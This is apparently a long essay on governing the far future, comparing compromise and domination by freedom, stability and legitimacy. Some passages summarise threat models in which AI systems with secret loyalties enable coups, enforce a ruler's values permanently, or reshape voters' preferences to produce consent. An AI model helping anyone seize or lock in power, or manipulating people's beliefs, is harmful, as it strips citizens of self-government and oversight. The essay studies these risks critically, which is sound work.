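When groups divide the universe, they may also divide control over the people in it. Suppose C's leaders bargain for 25 units and the right to make all the rules there. A woman born in C's territory who doubts its creed could be much less free than under a ruler who didn't care what she believed. The other groups have promised not to interfere, so they would have to break the agreement to help her.

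Nozick's argument gives C's leaders less support than they might hope. He allows strict rules in small communities partly because members meet face to face and can't avoid behaviour that offends them, and partly because they may own their land together. He thinks a nation should let people opt out of its requirements, since its citizens need never meet those who live differently. A territory of many galaxies is far more like a nation than a small community, so by Nozick's reasoning, dissenters there should be able to opt out without emigrating.

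A compromise can also let a majority restrict a minority's freedom. Nozick asks whether most voters in a village may ban nudity in the streets, hand-holding by mixed-race couples, or going out without a badge that proves one has given to the poor. He admits that he cannot see where to draw the line. The stakes would be greater if A voted to keep all distant space wild, because B's members would lose the one thing they live for, even though they kept every ordinary liberty.

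Pettit's "tough-luck test" helps with such cases. People who lose a vote should be able to see the loss as bad luck rather than the act of a power that is hostile or indifferent to them. They can if they share control equally and the system responds to them as much as to others. If A outvotes B on every question about distant space, B has good reason to think the system ignores B. To pass the test, the system would need limits on what a majority can ban, or trades in which B wins the issues it cares about most.

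Some people might even bargain their freedom away. Nozick thinks a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, while John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom cannot include the freedom to give it up. If everyone signed such contracts, Nozick says, the framework would stop working until the next generation came of age. But if people stop dying or having children, one generation's contracts could last for ever.

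### Freedom as an end or a means

How much these losses matter depends partly on whether freedom is good in itself. Nozick thinks people have rights that forbid others to use them as tools, so a happier future cannot justify violating those rights. Pettit argues more practically that governments do best when they concentrate on a few values that serve many needs. Non-domination, or protection from arbitrary power, is such a value because it also requires education, a basic income or its equivalent, and fair courts. He accepts that other values exist but thinks this one is enough to guide a just state. A liberal critic, in an exchange that includes *Response to Eric MacGilvray's Review of The Well-Ordered Republic*, objects to giving non-domination strict priority over everything else.

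Someone who cares only about welfare will sometimes prefer the less free future. By B's values, the compromise in which B gets 74 of the 100 units loses about a quarter of all the good that could exist, so that others can build sanctuaries and live quietly near home. If a ruler would fill that quarter with happy minds, a strict utilitarian in B has no reason to regret that C's members never got to choose. Many people find this conclusion repellent. They think a life can go worse because someone else controls it, even if it feels just as good.

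Mill was a utilitarian, but he thought choosing one's own way of life was part of well-being, as well as a way to find out what well-being requires. He argued that because people disagree about how to live and are often wrong, society should let them carry out "experiments in living" and learn from the results. Nozick makes a similar case by contrasting two ways of finding a good society. People can design the best one and build it, or they can filter, which means starting with many different communities and abandoning or changing the ones they dislike. He asks us to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and wonders whether we are in a much better position.

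Uncertainty about what is good is therefore a strong reason for even a pure welfarist to value freedom. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler who chooses a design today has a 20% chance of finding the best one and will use all resources for whichever design they choose. Free communities have a 60% chance of eventually finding the best design, but will use only half of the resources for it, because many people will prefer something else. The expected share of resources going to the best design is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% under freedom, compared with 20% under the ruler. If free communities used only a quarter of the resources for the best design once they found it, their expected share would fall to 15%, and the ruler would be the better choice.

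A ruler could also order experiments. Nozick concedes that taxing people who refused to innovate might produce more experiments than freedom does, since free people may choose to stagnate. But the ruler would decide which results counted as success and when to stop experimenting, and could make the same mistake in both decisions.

A more serious weakness of the filter is that it favours communities their members want to live in, which are not always good ones. A community that treats its animals or digital workers terribly could still attract plenty of happy residents, and its victims can't leave. Experiments also wouldn't settle the dispute between B and C if people in both territories were delighted with what they had built. People who are free to discover what is good may not do so. Ramsahoye calls it a lesser moral catastrophe if many decent cultures last for ever but never learn from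 each other.

People who weigh freedom against welfare also disagree about whether the two share a common measure. Yumatle (2015), in *Pluralism*, contrasts monists, who think one supreme value explains the worth of all the others, with pluralists, who think there are several values that can't be reduced to one. For a monist, enough welfare can fully make up for lost freedom. A pluralist can still choose the happier future, but will think that something valuable has been permanently lost.

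### What an assessor should ask

Whichever idea of freedom an assessor prefers, it helps to ask who can interfere with people, who can stop them, and who can leave.

| Arrangement | Who can interfere? | Who can stop them? | Who can leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindly ruler | The ruler | Nobody | Anyone the ruler lets go |
| Sealed territories for each group | The group's leaders | Nobody outside, and perhaps nobody inside | Nobody |
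| Majority rule over all of space | Any lasting majority | Nobody, unless minorities have protected rights | Nobody, since the same law applies everywhere |
| Federation with a right of exit | Local leaders, and whoever enforces the right | Courts, voters and other groups, if they stay independent | Anyone who knows of another place and can reach it |

The answers should describe what people can do, since a ruler's good intentions can hide how much power the ruler has. An assessor should also ask the same questions about the people with the least power, such as a child in a closed community or a being designed to serve, because the powerful will be free in almost any of these futures.

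## Judging the two futures by stability

Kind rulers and rights of exit matter much less if they last only a few generations. A society's peace, institutions and values can each be stable without the others. Peace is stable if groups keep settling their disputes without violence, institutions are stable if the same bodies keep deciding by the same rules, and values are stable if the people in power keep wanting the same things. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power after Mao's death in 1976 but gave up many of the goals he had used that power to pursue. The United States has kept one constitution since 1789, through a civil war and great changes in its citizens' beliefs about race and the status of women.

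Stability multiplies whatever a future is worth, so it isn't good in itself. A future worth *v* a year that lasts *T* years is worth *v* × *T*. If *v* is negative, meaning each year is worse than extinction, a regime that lasts a million years does a thousand times as much harm as one that lasts a thousand. Even a mildly good regime can do harm by lasting if it prevents a better one.

### A world that can switch between the two

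Suppose the world is always under either compromise or domination. Each year, a compromise has a probability *a* of collapsing into domination, and a domination has a probability *b* of opening up into compromise. Let *p* be the share of years that the world spends under compromise in the long run. Collapses then happen at a rate of *p* × *a* and openings at a rate of (1 − *p*) × *b*. Because the two alternate, these rates must be equal, which gives

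*p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*)

Suppose compromise has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of giving way to domination (*a*), and domination has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of giving way to compromise (*b*). Compromise then lasts 1,000 years on average and domination 100,000, so the world spends about 1% of its time under compromise. If compromise scores 0.9 and domination 0.1, the long-run average is about 0.108, and raising compromise's score to 1 adds only about 0.001.

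| Chance of collapse each year (*a*) | Chance of opening each year (*b*) | Long-run share under compromise | Years for the effect of the starting point to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 690 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 6,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 630 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 690 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Never | 0% | 690 |
| Never | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 69,000 |

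The long-run share doesn't depend on which future comes first. Someone who believed the first row should therefore care much more about changing the two rates than about starting with a compromise. Making domination ten times easier to escape would raise compromise's share as much as making compromise ten times harder to break. The starting arrangement determines the long-run outcome only if neither future ever gives way to the other.

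The model leaves out some important possibilities. A ruler might use up most of the stars during the first domination, leaving little to share under later compromises. Collapse in one galaxy might never spread to others, in which case 1% could mean that one region in a hundred is under compromise at any time. The rates may also change, especially if a regime gets better at protecting itself.

### What has ended totalitarian regimes

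The historical figures are much more hopeful than those in the first row. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than 13 years, and Communist rule in Russia lasted 74. If domination typically lasted 74 years and compromise 200, the world would spend 73% of its time under compromise. The 200-year figure fits the American constitution, which is unusually long-lived, but even if compromises lasted only 50 years, the share would be 40%. A pessimist therefore needs a reason to expect future dominations to last far longer than past ones. In 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan posted extracts from a draft on the subject on Econlib and asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky.

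In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan argues that the main weakness of totalitarian regimes was succession. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions starved. Their successors were less willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands. By the 1980s the Soviet leadership was running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years. It chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan thinks the Soviet leaders could have avoided this by considering only hardliners.

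He thinks successors softened mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off from those countries, but it then stops learning from them and falls behind, until they can remove it at little risk to themselves. A worldwide regime would escape this dilemma because it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in Orwell's *1984*, might escape it too, though each additional state would be another that might liberalise.

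Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, since they already kept the public afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. But they failed to catch secret sceptics inside the ruling party. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify them, and a ruler who didn't age would rarely need a successor.

This account rests mostly on two regimes, the Soviet Union under Khrushchev and China under Deng. Both leaders made their governments much less brutal but kept power within one party, so neither change counts as an opening in the two-state model. Estimating *b* from the number of regimes that became milder would therefore make it too high.

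Caplan also estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. Treating his figures as constant yearly risks gives rough values for *a*. The last column of the table assumes that *b* is 1 in 100,000.

| Number of independent countries | Caplan's probability | Yearly risk (*a*) | Long-run share under compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
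| Does not fall | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| No assumption | 5% | 1 in 19,500 | 16% |
| Falls to one | 25% | 1 in 3,500 | 3% |

Caplan offers these numbers as guesses, and there are gentler forms of domination than totalitarianism, so the true risk of collapse could be higher. The numbers reflect his view that a single world government is extremely dangerous. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy but might not remain one.

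Readers of Caplan's Econlib post had the same disagreement. One argued that a carefully planned world federation would have no foreign enemies, the usual excuse would-be despots give for taking emergency powers. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutional limits, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. There has never been a world government, so we can't settle this from history. But if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, keeping many fully independent states could be fatal, and humanity might have to accept a higher risk of collapse into domination to survive.

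### How values could become permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe institutions that could outlast their founders because machines would enforce the founders' rules. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, explains how a dominant power might do this:

1. It trains an AI system to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It makes all police and military machines obey the constitution and consult this system in unclear cases.
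3. It stores copies of the system in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

The last step would be like bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court disagreed about what they had meant.

Succession would then no longer be a weakness, nor would it be for a ruler who could live for ever or copy their own mind. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also edit their own minds, as a zealot might to make their faith immune to evidence. Outside shocks could become rarer too. Once people have invented nearly everything they ever will, new technology will no longer upset the balance of power, and good forecasting could protect a government from most natural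 disasters and its own mistakes.

A regime wouldn't need all these tools at the start. If it could hold power for ten years, it might use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. Forethought calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 95% chance of surviving each. It would have about a 36% chance of surviving twenty periods, which add up to more than 10 million years. A regime with a constant 1 in 100,000 chance of falling each year would have practically no chance of lasting that long. The two-state model therefore overestimates the chance of escape from domination if rulers keep getting better at keeping power.

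The same tools could protect a compromise. Two countries could build a treaty into every military machine on both sides, if each could check the other's machines. If star systems are easy to defend, many independent powers could survive side by side without a treaty. Lock-in technology could therefore bring both *a* and *b* close to zero, and whichever arrangement was locked in first would last.

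Domination might well be more stable than compromise, since a single ruler can decide alone to make their power permanent, while the parties to a compromise have to agree on what to preserve. MacAskill thinks many people would try to make their power permanent. Keeping power helps a person protect whatever they value, and giving it up can seem reckless if fascists might take over later.

### Whether any institution could become that dominant

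Goldstein and Salib object that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument starts from an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights are meant to stop one from emerging, and Goldstein and Salib don't see why groups in a free society would agree to create it. Groups that want to make a bargain binding can already use contracts, legislation and constitutions, which vary in strength and need not be permanent.

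They are right that technology alone doesn't explain how one institution would come to dominate the rest. Caplan was also sceptical in 2008, when he thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could keep it to itself long enough to subjugate the world. But Forethought expects AI progress to speed up so sharply that a country with a small lead could soon have a decisive advantage. If that happens, the past is a poor guide to whether one country could dominate. A group that took power in a coup also wouldn't need anyone else to agree.

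The objection is also weaker if star systems are easy to defend, because the first division of space could then last without a dominant institution. Goldstein and Salib's reply therefore works better against one group's permanent rule over everyone than against a permanent, very unequal division.

They also doubt that people could avoid unwelcome moral arguments forever, because isolation can be harmful. A moral visionary who retreats to the desert keeps his beliefs but may die there, while one who goes out to preach may be persuaded by somebody else. This reasoning is fair for people living among competitors, but it doesn't apply to the owner of a well-defended galaxy, who could refuse to listen for a billion years and lose nothing.

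Even if values became fixed, Goldstein and Salib think the future could go well, since markets can make selfish people better off. But they measure welfare by how far people satisfy their preferences, and they admit that lock-in would be more worrying if what matters is something else, such as pleasure, art or friendship.

### Correcting mistakes and keeping promises

Goldstein and Salib argue for democracy on the grounds that it is good at correcting errors. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without knowing which policy is best. Democracies can also change their own procedures, for example by constitutional amendment. Goldstein and Salib expect error correction to matter more in the far future, when people will be less sure which policies will work and a long-lived dictator could keep a bad one going for much longer.

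The formula for switching between futures also shows how much correcting mistakes quickly can matter. Suppose a society makes a serious mistake after every 100 years of good government, on average. If voters correct each mistake within about 10 years, the society spends 9% of its time living with one. If a ruler takes 100 years to correct each one, the society spends half its time living with a mistake. But elections won't correct mistakes that voters don't notice or don't mind, such as cruelty to animals.

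Correction also depends on losers accepting the result. Goldstein and Salib say losers accept it because they expect other chances to win. Parties that take turns in office can expect this, but B and C can't if A's members always vote together on distant space. B and C need some other reason to stay loyal, such as a guaranteed share that A can't vote away.

Constitutional rights could provide such a guarantee because, like the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, they are hard to take back. Goldstein and Salib think believable promises will be worth more as weapons become more destructive. But when promises are hard to take back, bad ones are also hard to correct, such as one that leaves C's dissidents at the mercy of C's leaders.

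### A truce or an agreement

Rawls distinguished two kinds of peace between groups with different values. In a *modus vivendi*, each side keeps the peace because it would lose too much by fighting, so the peace lasts only while the balance of power does. In an *overlapping consensus*, each side supports the same basic terms for its own moral reasons, and would continue to support them if it became stronger. Rawls's example was religious toleration. In the sixteenth century, many Catholics and Protestants thought a ruler had a duty to uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only while neither side could win. Later believers came to think that forcing a person's conscience was wrong, and did not want to return to persecution when they became more powerful.

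The three groups show how a truce can fail. Suppose B and C have split the 99 distant units, with about 74 going to B and 25 to C, and C then grows until it would have an even chance of winning a war. If the war would destroy a fifth of the units, C can expect about 40 by fighting, compared with the 25 it has. C will fight unless B offers it a larger share. B may prefer to attack early, while it is still stronger.

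An endorsed agreement would survive C's growth, but linear values make it hard to endorse one. For a strict member of B, every unit of sanctuaries means a unit of happiness lost. Rawls thought that classical utilitarians might support liberal institutions as a workable approximation to what their theory required, partly because they knew too little about society to do better. But if reliable forecasts showed that B could take everything with little loss, a utilitarian who had supported the agreement only out of ignorance would have no reason to keep it. The agreement would be safer if B's members also valued fairness, or were unsure that their theory was right.

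Gaus (2018) argues in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* that diversity can sometimes make a society more stable, although many people assume that shared values do. He imagines Alf and Betty, who disagree about which of two rules is more just. Each would most like both of them to follow the rule they prefer, but would rather share the other's rule than follow different ones. Whichever rule they settle on can then last, even though one of them will always think it second best. This result depends on how much they value living under shared rules and how unjust they find each other's choice.

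Diversity can help a rule spread, because a rule becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose the members of a group of 100 vary widely in how readily they will follow a rule. One will follow it whatever happens, another will join once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 end up following it. But if the group is split into two camps, with 50 people who follow the rule from the start and 50 who will join only after 60 have, it never spreads beyond the first 50. This matches Gaus's view that varied populations sometimes agree on rules more easily, but that deep polarisation prevents agreement. He adds that elections can make polarisation worse when each side hopes to impose its own idea of justice after the next victory. He would have everyone share a few fundamental rules and leave the rest to smaller networks of people with common problems.

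A society where everyone shares one morality may also cope badly with change. Gaus compares it to a farm with a single crop, which can do very well until conditions change. Strict rules about sex made more sense before effective contraception and antibiotics. Societies that already had dissenters arguing for more freedom could adapt quickly when these arrived, while more uniform societies found it harder.

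These are good reasons to expect a diverse compromise to last on Earth, but they are weaker for the far future. Alf and Betty have to live with each other, whereas B and C could live in galaxies whose inhabitants never meet. If technology and the environment eventually stop changing, a single moral code would also have little to adapt to, so its uniformity would be less of a weakness. Diversity would help most during the transition, when conditions are changing fast and people have yet to settle the terms of the compromise.

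### Competition that wears values down

A compromise can stay peaceful and keep its institutions but still lose what made it good. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete with values that favour growth and power for their own sake. Groups that care about beauty, consciousness or preventing suffering may have to devote resources to those things, while a "locust-like" group can put everything into expansion.

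A group whose resources grow slightly faster than everyone else's can end up with nearly all of them if the advantage lasts, even if nobody breaks an agreement or uses force. Suppose the group starts with 1% of all resources and grows 1% a year faster than everyone else. It will have half of everything after about 460 years and 99% after about 920.

Other groups might protect themselves from a fast-expanding rival by expanding just as fast and waiting until the race was over to use their resources for what they value. This is easiest for patient groups with linear values, such as B, which could fill its galaxies with happy minds later. It is harder for people who care about how they live in the meantime, or who refuse to use methods they think are wrong. If the fastest way to expand required enormous numbers of suffering workers, a group that hated suffering couldn't use this method without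 giving up its own values.

One commenter on the talk estimated that leaving locust-like groups completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter would want serious precautions if attackers had the advantage in space, or if nobody yet knew whether they did. If defenders have the advantage, the danger mostly ends once groups have claimed all the territory, since a fast-growing group can't take it from well-defended owners.

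Domination would end this competition, but only by locking in the winner's values, and the winner might be a group that puts growth above everything else. The agreements that prevent races for space could also end it, since groups with guaranteed shares would have no reason to neglect what they care about to grow faster. But whoever enforced them would have to be strong enough to restrain the fastest-growing group.

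### Keeping the peace while values change

Ord and MacAskill's *long reflection* is meant to combine stable peace with open values. As in the best state on Karnofsky's list, people would put off every irreversible step, including settling other stars, while they worked out what a good society would be. This period might last many centuries.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, *viatopia*, a state of the world from which society can guide itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. When he introduced the idea, he thought such a world would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and careful ways of making major decisions. A later definition adds a threshold of half the value of the best feasible future. A compromise fits the first description much more naturally than a dictatorship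 does, though a dictator who kept the peace and meant to hand over power might also qualify.

Goldstein and Salib worry that a long reflection would be illiberal in practice. Free societies tend to grow, and growth brings radical change. If the world economy grew 3% a year, it would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years. A society that wanted to spend those 200 years preparing for such a change would have to prevent it in the meantime, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development.

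Supporters could reply that they want to delay only what nobody can undo. People could get much richer, cure diseases and invent new art while leaving distant galaxies unclaimed. This answers only part of the objection, because new technology can be as hard to reverse as a settlement, and growth could make some groups much stronger than others before the reflection ended. Waiting also means losing galaxies, since the expansion of the universe carries more of them out of reach every year.

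Goldstein and Salib consider two other ways to understand the long reflection. The first is that it may already have begun, since free societies have been arguing about values for centuries, but then it is unclear what its supporters want to add. The second is that a superintelligent AI could do the reflecting, and might get through millions of years of human thought in an hour. Forcing people to obey its conclusions would be illiberal, but if people were free to reject them, they might ignore anything that seemed too strange.

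Somebody would also have to enforce the delay, because each group could gain by leaving first. A government that could hold everyone on Earth for centuries would be strong enough to rule permanently, and it could always claim that people had not reflected enough. Shorter periods might be safer. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a short period of reflection could lead to a longer one, much as a regime might turn ten years in power into twenty. The risk could depend on what happens when each period ends. If the ban on leaving expires unless A, B and C all vote to renew it, no single group can keep the others waiting, but any one of them can restart the race. If the ban continues unless all three vote to end it, any one group can keep the others on Earth forever.

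## Judging the two futures by legitimacy

Legitimacy is the standing to make decisions that bind other people, and it is separate from how good those decisions are. A government could rule everyone on Earth peacefully and kindly for centuries, and some of them would still want to know what gave it the right. Similarly, a stranger who breaks into your house and reorganises your finances may do it very well, but has no right to manage your money.

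### Obedience, belief and the right to rule

People may obey a ruler out of fear, or because they believe the ruler has a right to their obedience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber traced this belief to long tradition, faith in a particular leader or trust in the law, and thought it produced a steadier order than self-interest or habit. Philosophers more often study whether the ruler actually has that right. Subjects who worship their emperor as a god firmly believe in his right to rule, but he may not have it.

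A ruler who had machines that followed orders and who controlled schools and news might get people to obey and believe in the regime for as long as it lasted. If a poll then found that 99% of subjects approved, that would be good evidence that the regime was stable but poor evidence that it had a right to rule.

Legitimacy also differs from justice. Rawls thought legitimacy demanded less than justice, so a legitimate government could have some unjust laws. Pettit holds that a state with just laws is still illegitimate if it imposes them in the wrong way. It might therefore be legitimate to enforce a compromise that is a little unfair to C, and illegitimate for a ruler to impose even a perfect division of the 100 units.

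### Four tests of a right to rule

Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without their consent. People can consent when they found a state or join one later, and they can do so tacitly, for example by living there. Domination fails this test unless the subjects agreed to it. Compromise does better, but usually only the groups' leaders sign the terms. Even if 99.9% of eight billion people agreed in person, eight million would not have. Living under the terms shows very little consent if people have nowhere else to go.

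Because so few people consent to their government, many philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under ideal conditions. John Simmons objects that this confuses justifying a state with showing that it has authority over a particular person. A state may be justified because it is better than no state, but only a person's actual consent gives it the right to command that person. Similarly, a hotel can't bill you for a room you never booked, even if you would have enjoyed it. By Simmons's standard, neither future would have authority over people who never agreed to it. A federation that people joined individually and could really leave would come closest to meeting that standard.

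Under Rawls's "liberal principle of legitimacy", political power is legitimate only when people use it in line with a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse. Citizens don't have to actually consent. A ruler from B who told C's members that the universe should hold as much happiness as possible would be giving a reason that only B accepts. All three groups could much more plausibly endorse a constitution that protected each group's way of life.

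This principle depends on who counts as reasonable. Suppose C's members reject any constitution that lets B use most of the distant units. Then either the constitution is illegitimate or C's members are unreasonable. A ruler who may decide who is reasonable can therefore make any regime count as legitimate. Gaus and others require less agreement, since people can support the same arrangement for different reasons. A might accept a division for security, B because a war would waste resources, and C because its faith forbids conquest.

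Other philosophers think decisions bind people when they result from a fair democratic procedure. David Estlund objects that tossing a coin is fair too. The same objection applies to a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator, since the draw is fair but leaves one person ruling everybody else. Defenders of democracy answer that only democracy publicly treats people as equals and avoids subordinating some to others.

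That answer rules out the lottery, but it also counts against any compromise that gives people influence according to their wealth or weapons. And it can favour domination by a majority. If A's members outvote the others and close distant space for ever, someone who judges only the fairness of the procedure has to call the decision legitimate.

Under Joseph Raz's "service conception", an authority is legitimate if the people under it will act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by judging for themselves. For example, a driver who wants to stay safe may do better by obeying a flood warning than by judging the road alone. Of the four tests, this is the easiest for a dictator to pass, at least on some subjects, because a ruler with a superintelligent adviser could give excellent orders about medicine or asteroids.

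The ruler's case for legitimacy is much weaker on the question of how the galaxies should be used. If C's members are right to want sanctuaries, a ruler from B who orders them to build homes for happy minds makes them act against their own reasons. The orders help them only if B's values are correct, which is what the groups disagree about. Compromise can pass the legitimacy test on more modest grounds, by helping the groups avoid a war that they all have reason to avoid.

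### Whether time can cure a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI to take over a state without the mass cooperation that coups used to need. Soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing to take part, but AI systems might do their work instead. The danger is greatest if those systems are loyal to a leader instead of the law, if they have secret loyalties, or if only a few people can use the most capable ones.

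By the standards of consent, reasonable acceptance or democratic procedure, a group that took power like this would have no right to rule on its first day. If it then governed well for a million years, philosophers' accounts of legitimacy would lead to very different conclusions about its right to rule.

| Philosopher | Source of the right to rule | The regime after a million good years |
|---|---|---|
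| Locke | The consent of the governed | No right over anyone who has not freely accepted it |
| Rousseau | Citizens' part in making the laws | A right only if citizens now make the laws |
| Hobbes | A promise to obey in return for protection, even one made under threat | A right for as long as it protects people |
| Bentham | The happiness that laws produce | Each law that adds to happiness is legitimate |

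Hume gave the best reason not to judge a state's legitimacy by its origins alone. Nearly all states began in violence, so if a violent beginning permanently destroyed a state's authority, hardly any government today would be legitimate. Even on Locke's view, which bases legitimacy on consent, such a state can become legitimate if later generations give the consent its founders never obtained.

But some of the reasons for forgiving old wrongs may not hold in the far future. The conquerors and victims of the Norman Conquest are dead, and nobody can work out who would own which field if it had never happened. If people stop dying and keep perfect records, a usurper and the people he robbed could all be alive a million years later, and they could still ask him to return exactly what he took from them.

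A regime that usurped power more plausibly gains the right to rule when its subjects accept it while free to refuse than when enough time has passed. If time were enough, the most secure usurpers would benefit most, since they could just wait. A ruler who never risked being refused would remain a usurper however long he lasted. To gain the right to rule, he might hold a vote that he could lose, and return what he took to anyone who still had a claim to it.

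For a longtermist, a lot depends on how the wrong of a coup is counted. If people count it once, in the year of the coup, a million good years will outweigh it. If they think illegitimate rule makes every year 1% worse, the loss over a million years equals 10,000 good years. Others think nobody may carry out a coup, whatever follows, so their objection doesn't depend on how long the regime lasts. Anyone choosing between the two futures now is choosing before the coup, so even if its victims' descendants would one day accept the regime, the plotters would have to wrong people who are alive today.

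### Bargains the weak cannot refuse

A compromise can also have a tainted origin. In the three-group example, B and C split 99 units in proportion to their power, so B got about 74 and C about 25. Suppose that B attacked C just before the talks and took four fifths of its power. B would then have 38% of all power and C 2%, and the same rule would give C about 5 units. C would still sign, because it would do worse by fighting a war that destroyed resources.

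Hobbes would regard C's promise as binding, since he thought a promise to obey a threatening power established a sovereign as validly as a free agreement did. Locke thought promises extorted by force weren't binding. Most people would side with Locke here, because B created the weakness that made C sign.

They may be less sure if nobody attacked C and it has always been weak because it has few members and little wealth. B hasn't made C's alternatives worse, but C's signature still shows only that it prefers 25 units to nothing, not that it thinks the division is fair. A better sign would be C's willingness to sign even if refusing left it with a decent share, such as one based on its number of members.

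Requiring equal bargaining power would rule out nearly every compromise that could happen. Strong groups that expected to lose a lot from a fair division might refuse to negotiate and try to take everything. An unequal bargain may therefore be the best result available to C, and it might be wrong for C to break the peace over it. B still couldn't answer later complaints just by saying that C had agreed. The terms would have more authority if the groups could renegotiate them, especially if C had recovered enough by then to refuse.

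### Those who cannot take part

Most of those affected by either future will have no part in choosing it. If eight billion people set the terms for a civilisation that would eventually contain 80 trillion, only one person in 10,000 would have had a say. Animals can't vote or negotiate, and digital minds may not exist until others have decided what purpose they will serve.

It is impossible to get actual consent from all of these beings at the start. Kant's version of the social contract is more useful here, because he asked whether everyone subject to a law could have consented to it. The people who write the terms can consider whether someone born in the year 10,000 could accept them, even though they can't ask that person. They can also give each new generation a real chance to change the terms. Locke's idea that people consent when they join a society seems to require something like this,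 and a permanent division of the galaxies would make such changes very difficult.

Animals can't accept or reject a law even in principle, so somebody has to speak for them. In a compromise, their treatment depends on how much power the groups that care about them have. If groups A, B and C all profit from a cruel industry, all three may endorse a constitution that protects it. A dictator who loved animals would treat them better, but would have no more legitimate authority over them. Compromise may make it more likely that at least one powerful group cares about the excluded, but agreement can make a compromise legitimate only for those able to agree.

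Goldstein and Salib point out that if digital minds could vote, people might make AI voters cheaply and tune their preferences, so that whoever bought the most computing power would get the most votes. They suggest that a constitution could deny the vote to AIs that exist to do a particular person's bidding, limit AIs' total share of the vote, restrict how fast they copy themselves, or require some random variation in their political views.

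These rules would protect an existing electorate from being outvoted by large numbers of digital minds created to vote a certain way. But if digital minds have interests of their own, limiting a trillion of them to a tenth of the vote looks a lot like domination by the other voters. Goldstein and Salib accept that the best design depends partly on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally.

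### Consent that the powerful produce

A ruler who can't win people's agreement might change what they believe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a country that still holds elections. Biased AI systems from big technology companies help choose the candidates, who compete by offering larger state handouts. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. No coup takes place, and the voters might truthfully say they approve.

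This could happen without rulers intending it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, stress that people's preferences depend partly on the systems they deal with. A system that gives people what they choose can also change what they choose later, and then satisfy the preferences it helped create. A government run by such a system could become more popular every year without serving anyone better.

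The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a power doesn't justify it if the power itself produced that acceptance. By this principle, the founder who designs an electorate to share his views gains no legitimacy from its agreement, because the billions of voters are only repeating his own opinion.

But the principle would condemn almost every government if applied strictly, because states run schools and most citizens grow up approving of their own country. The test has to be whether people can hear the case against their rulers and would still approve of them after learning how they came to their views. A person who discovers that her teachers hid every criticism of the regime has much more reason to reconsider than someone who heard the criticisms and rejected them.

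Compromise has an advantage here, because B's members have every reason to tell C's members what is wrong with C, and vice versa. It loses that advantage if C's leaders seal off their territory, because later generations' support for the settlement would then mean as little as support from voters the founder had designed.

### Giving power away freely

Voters might decide to hand authority to one ruler or to an AI without anyone deceiving or threatening them. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever do this. Mills (2026) reported the dispute for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of that report, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some Anthropic employees think humans will and should hand over authority safely instead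 of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this portrayal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes Alexandr Wang of Meta, who opposed any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said losing all control would be a terrible price even for a cure for cancer.

After the report appeared, Amodei rejected the idea as well. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes, he doubted that autocracy makes better decisions than democracy. Even if it did, he wrote, people should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought the same argument ruled out government by AI. He also complained that people confuse an AI running the world with an AI driving a car or designing a drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control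 over to AI*, also treats whether machines should govern people as a separate question from whether they should do more work and make more decisions on their own.

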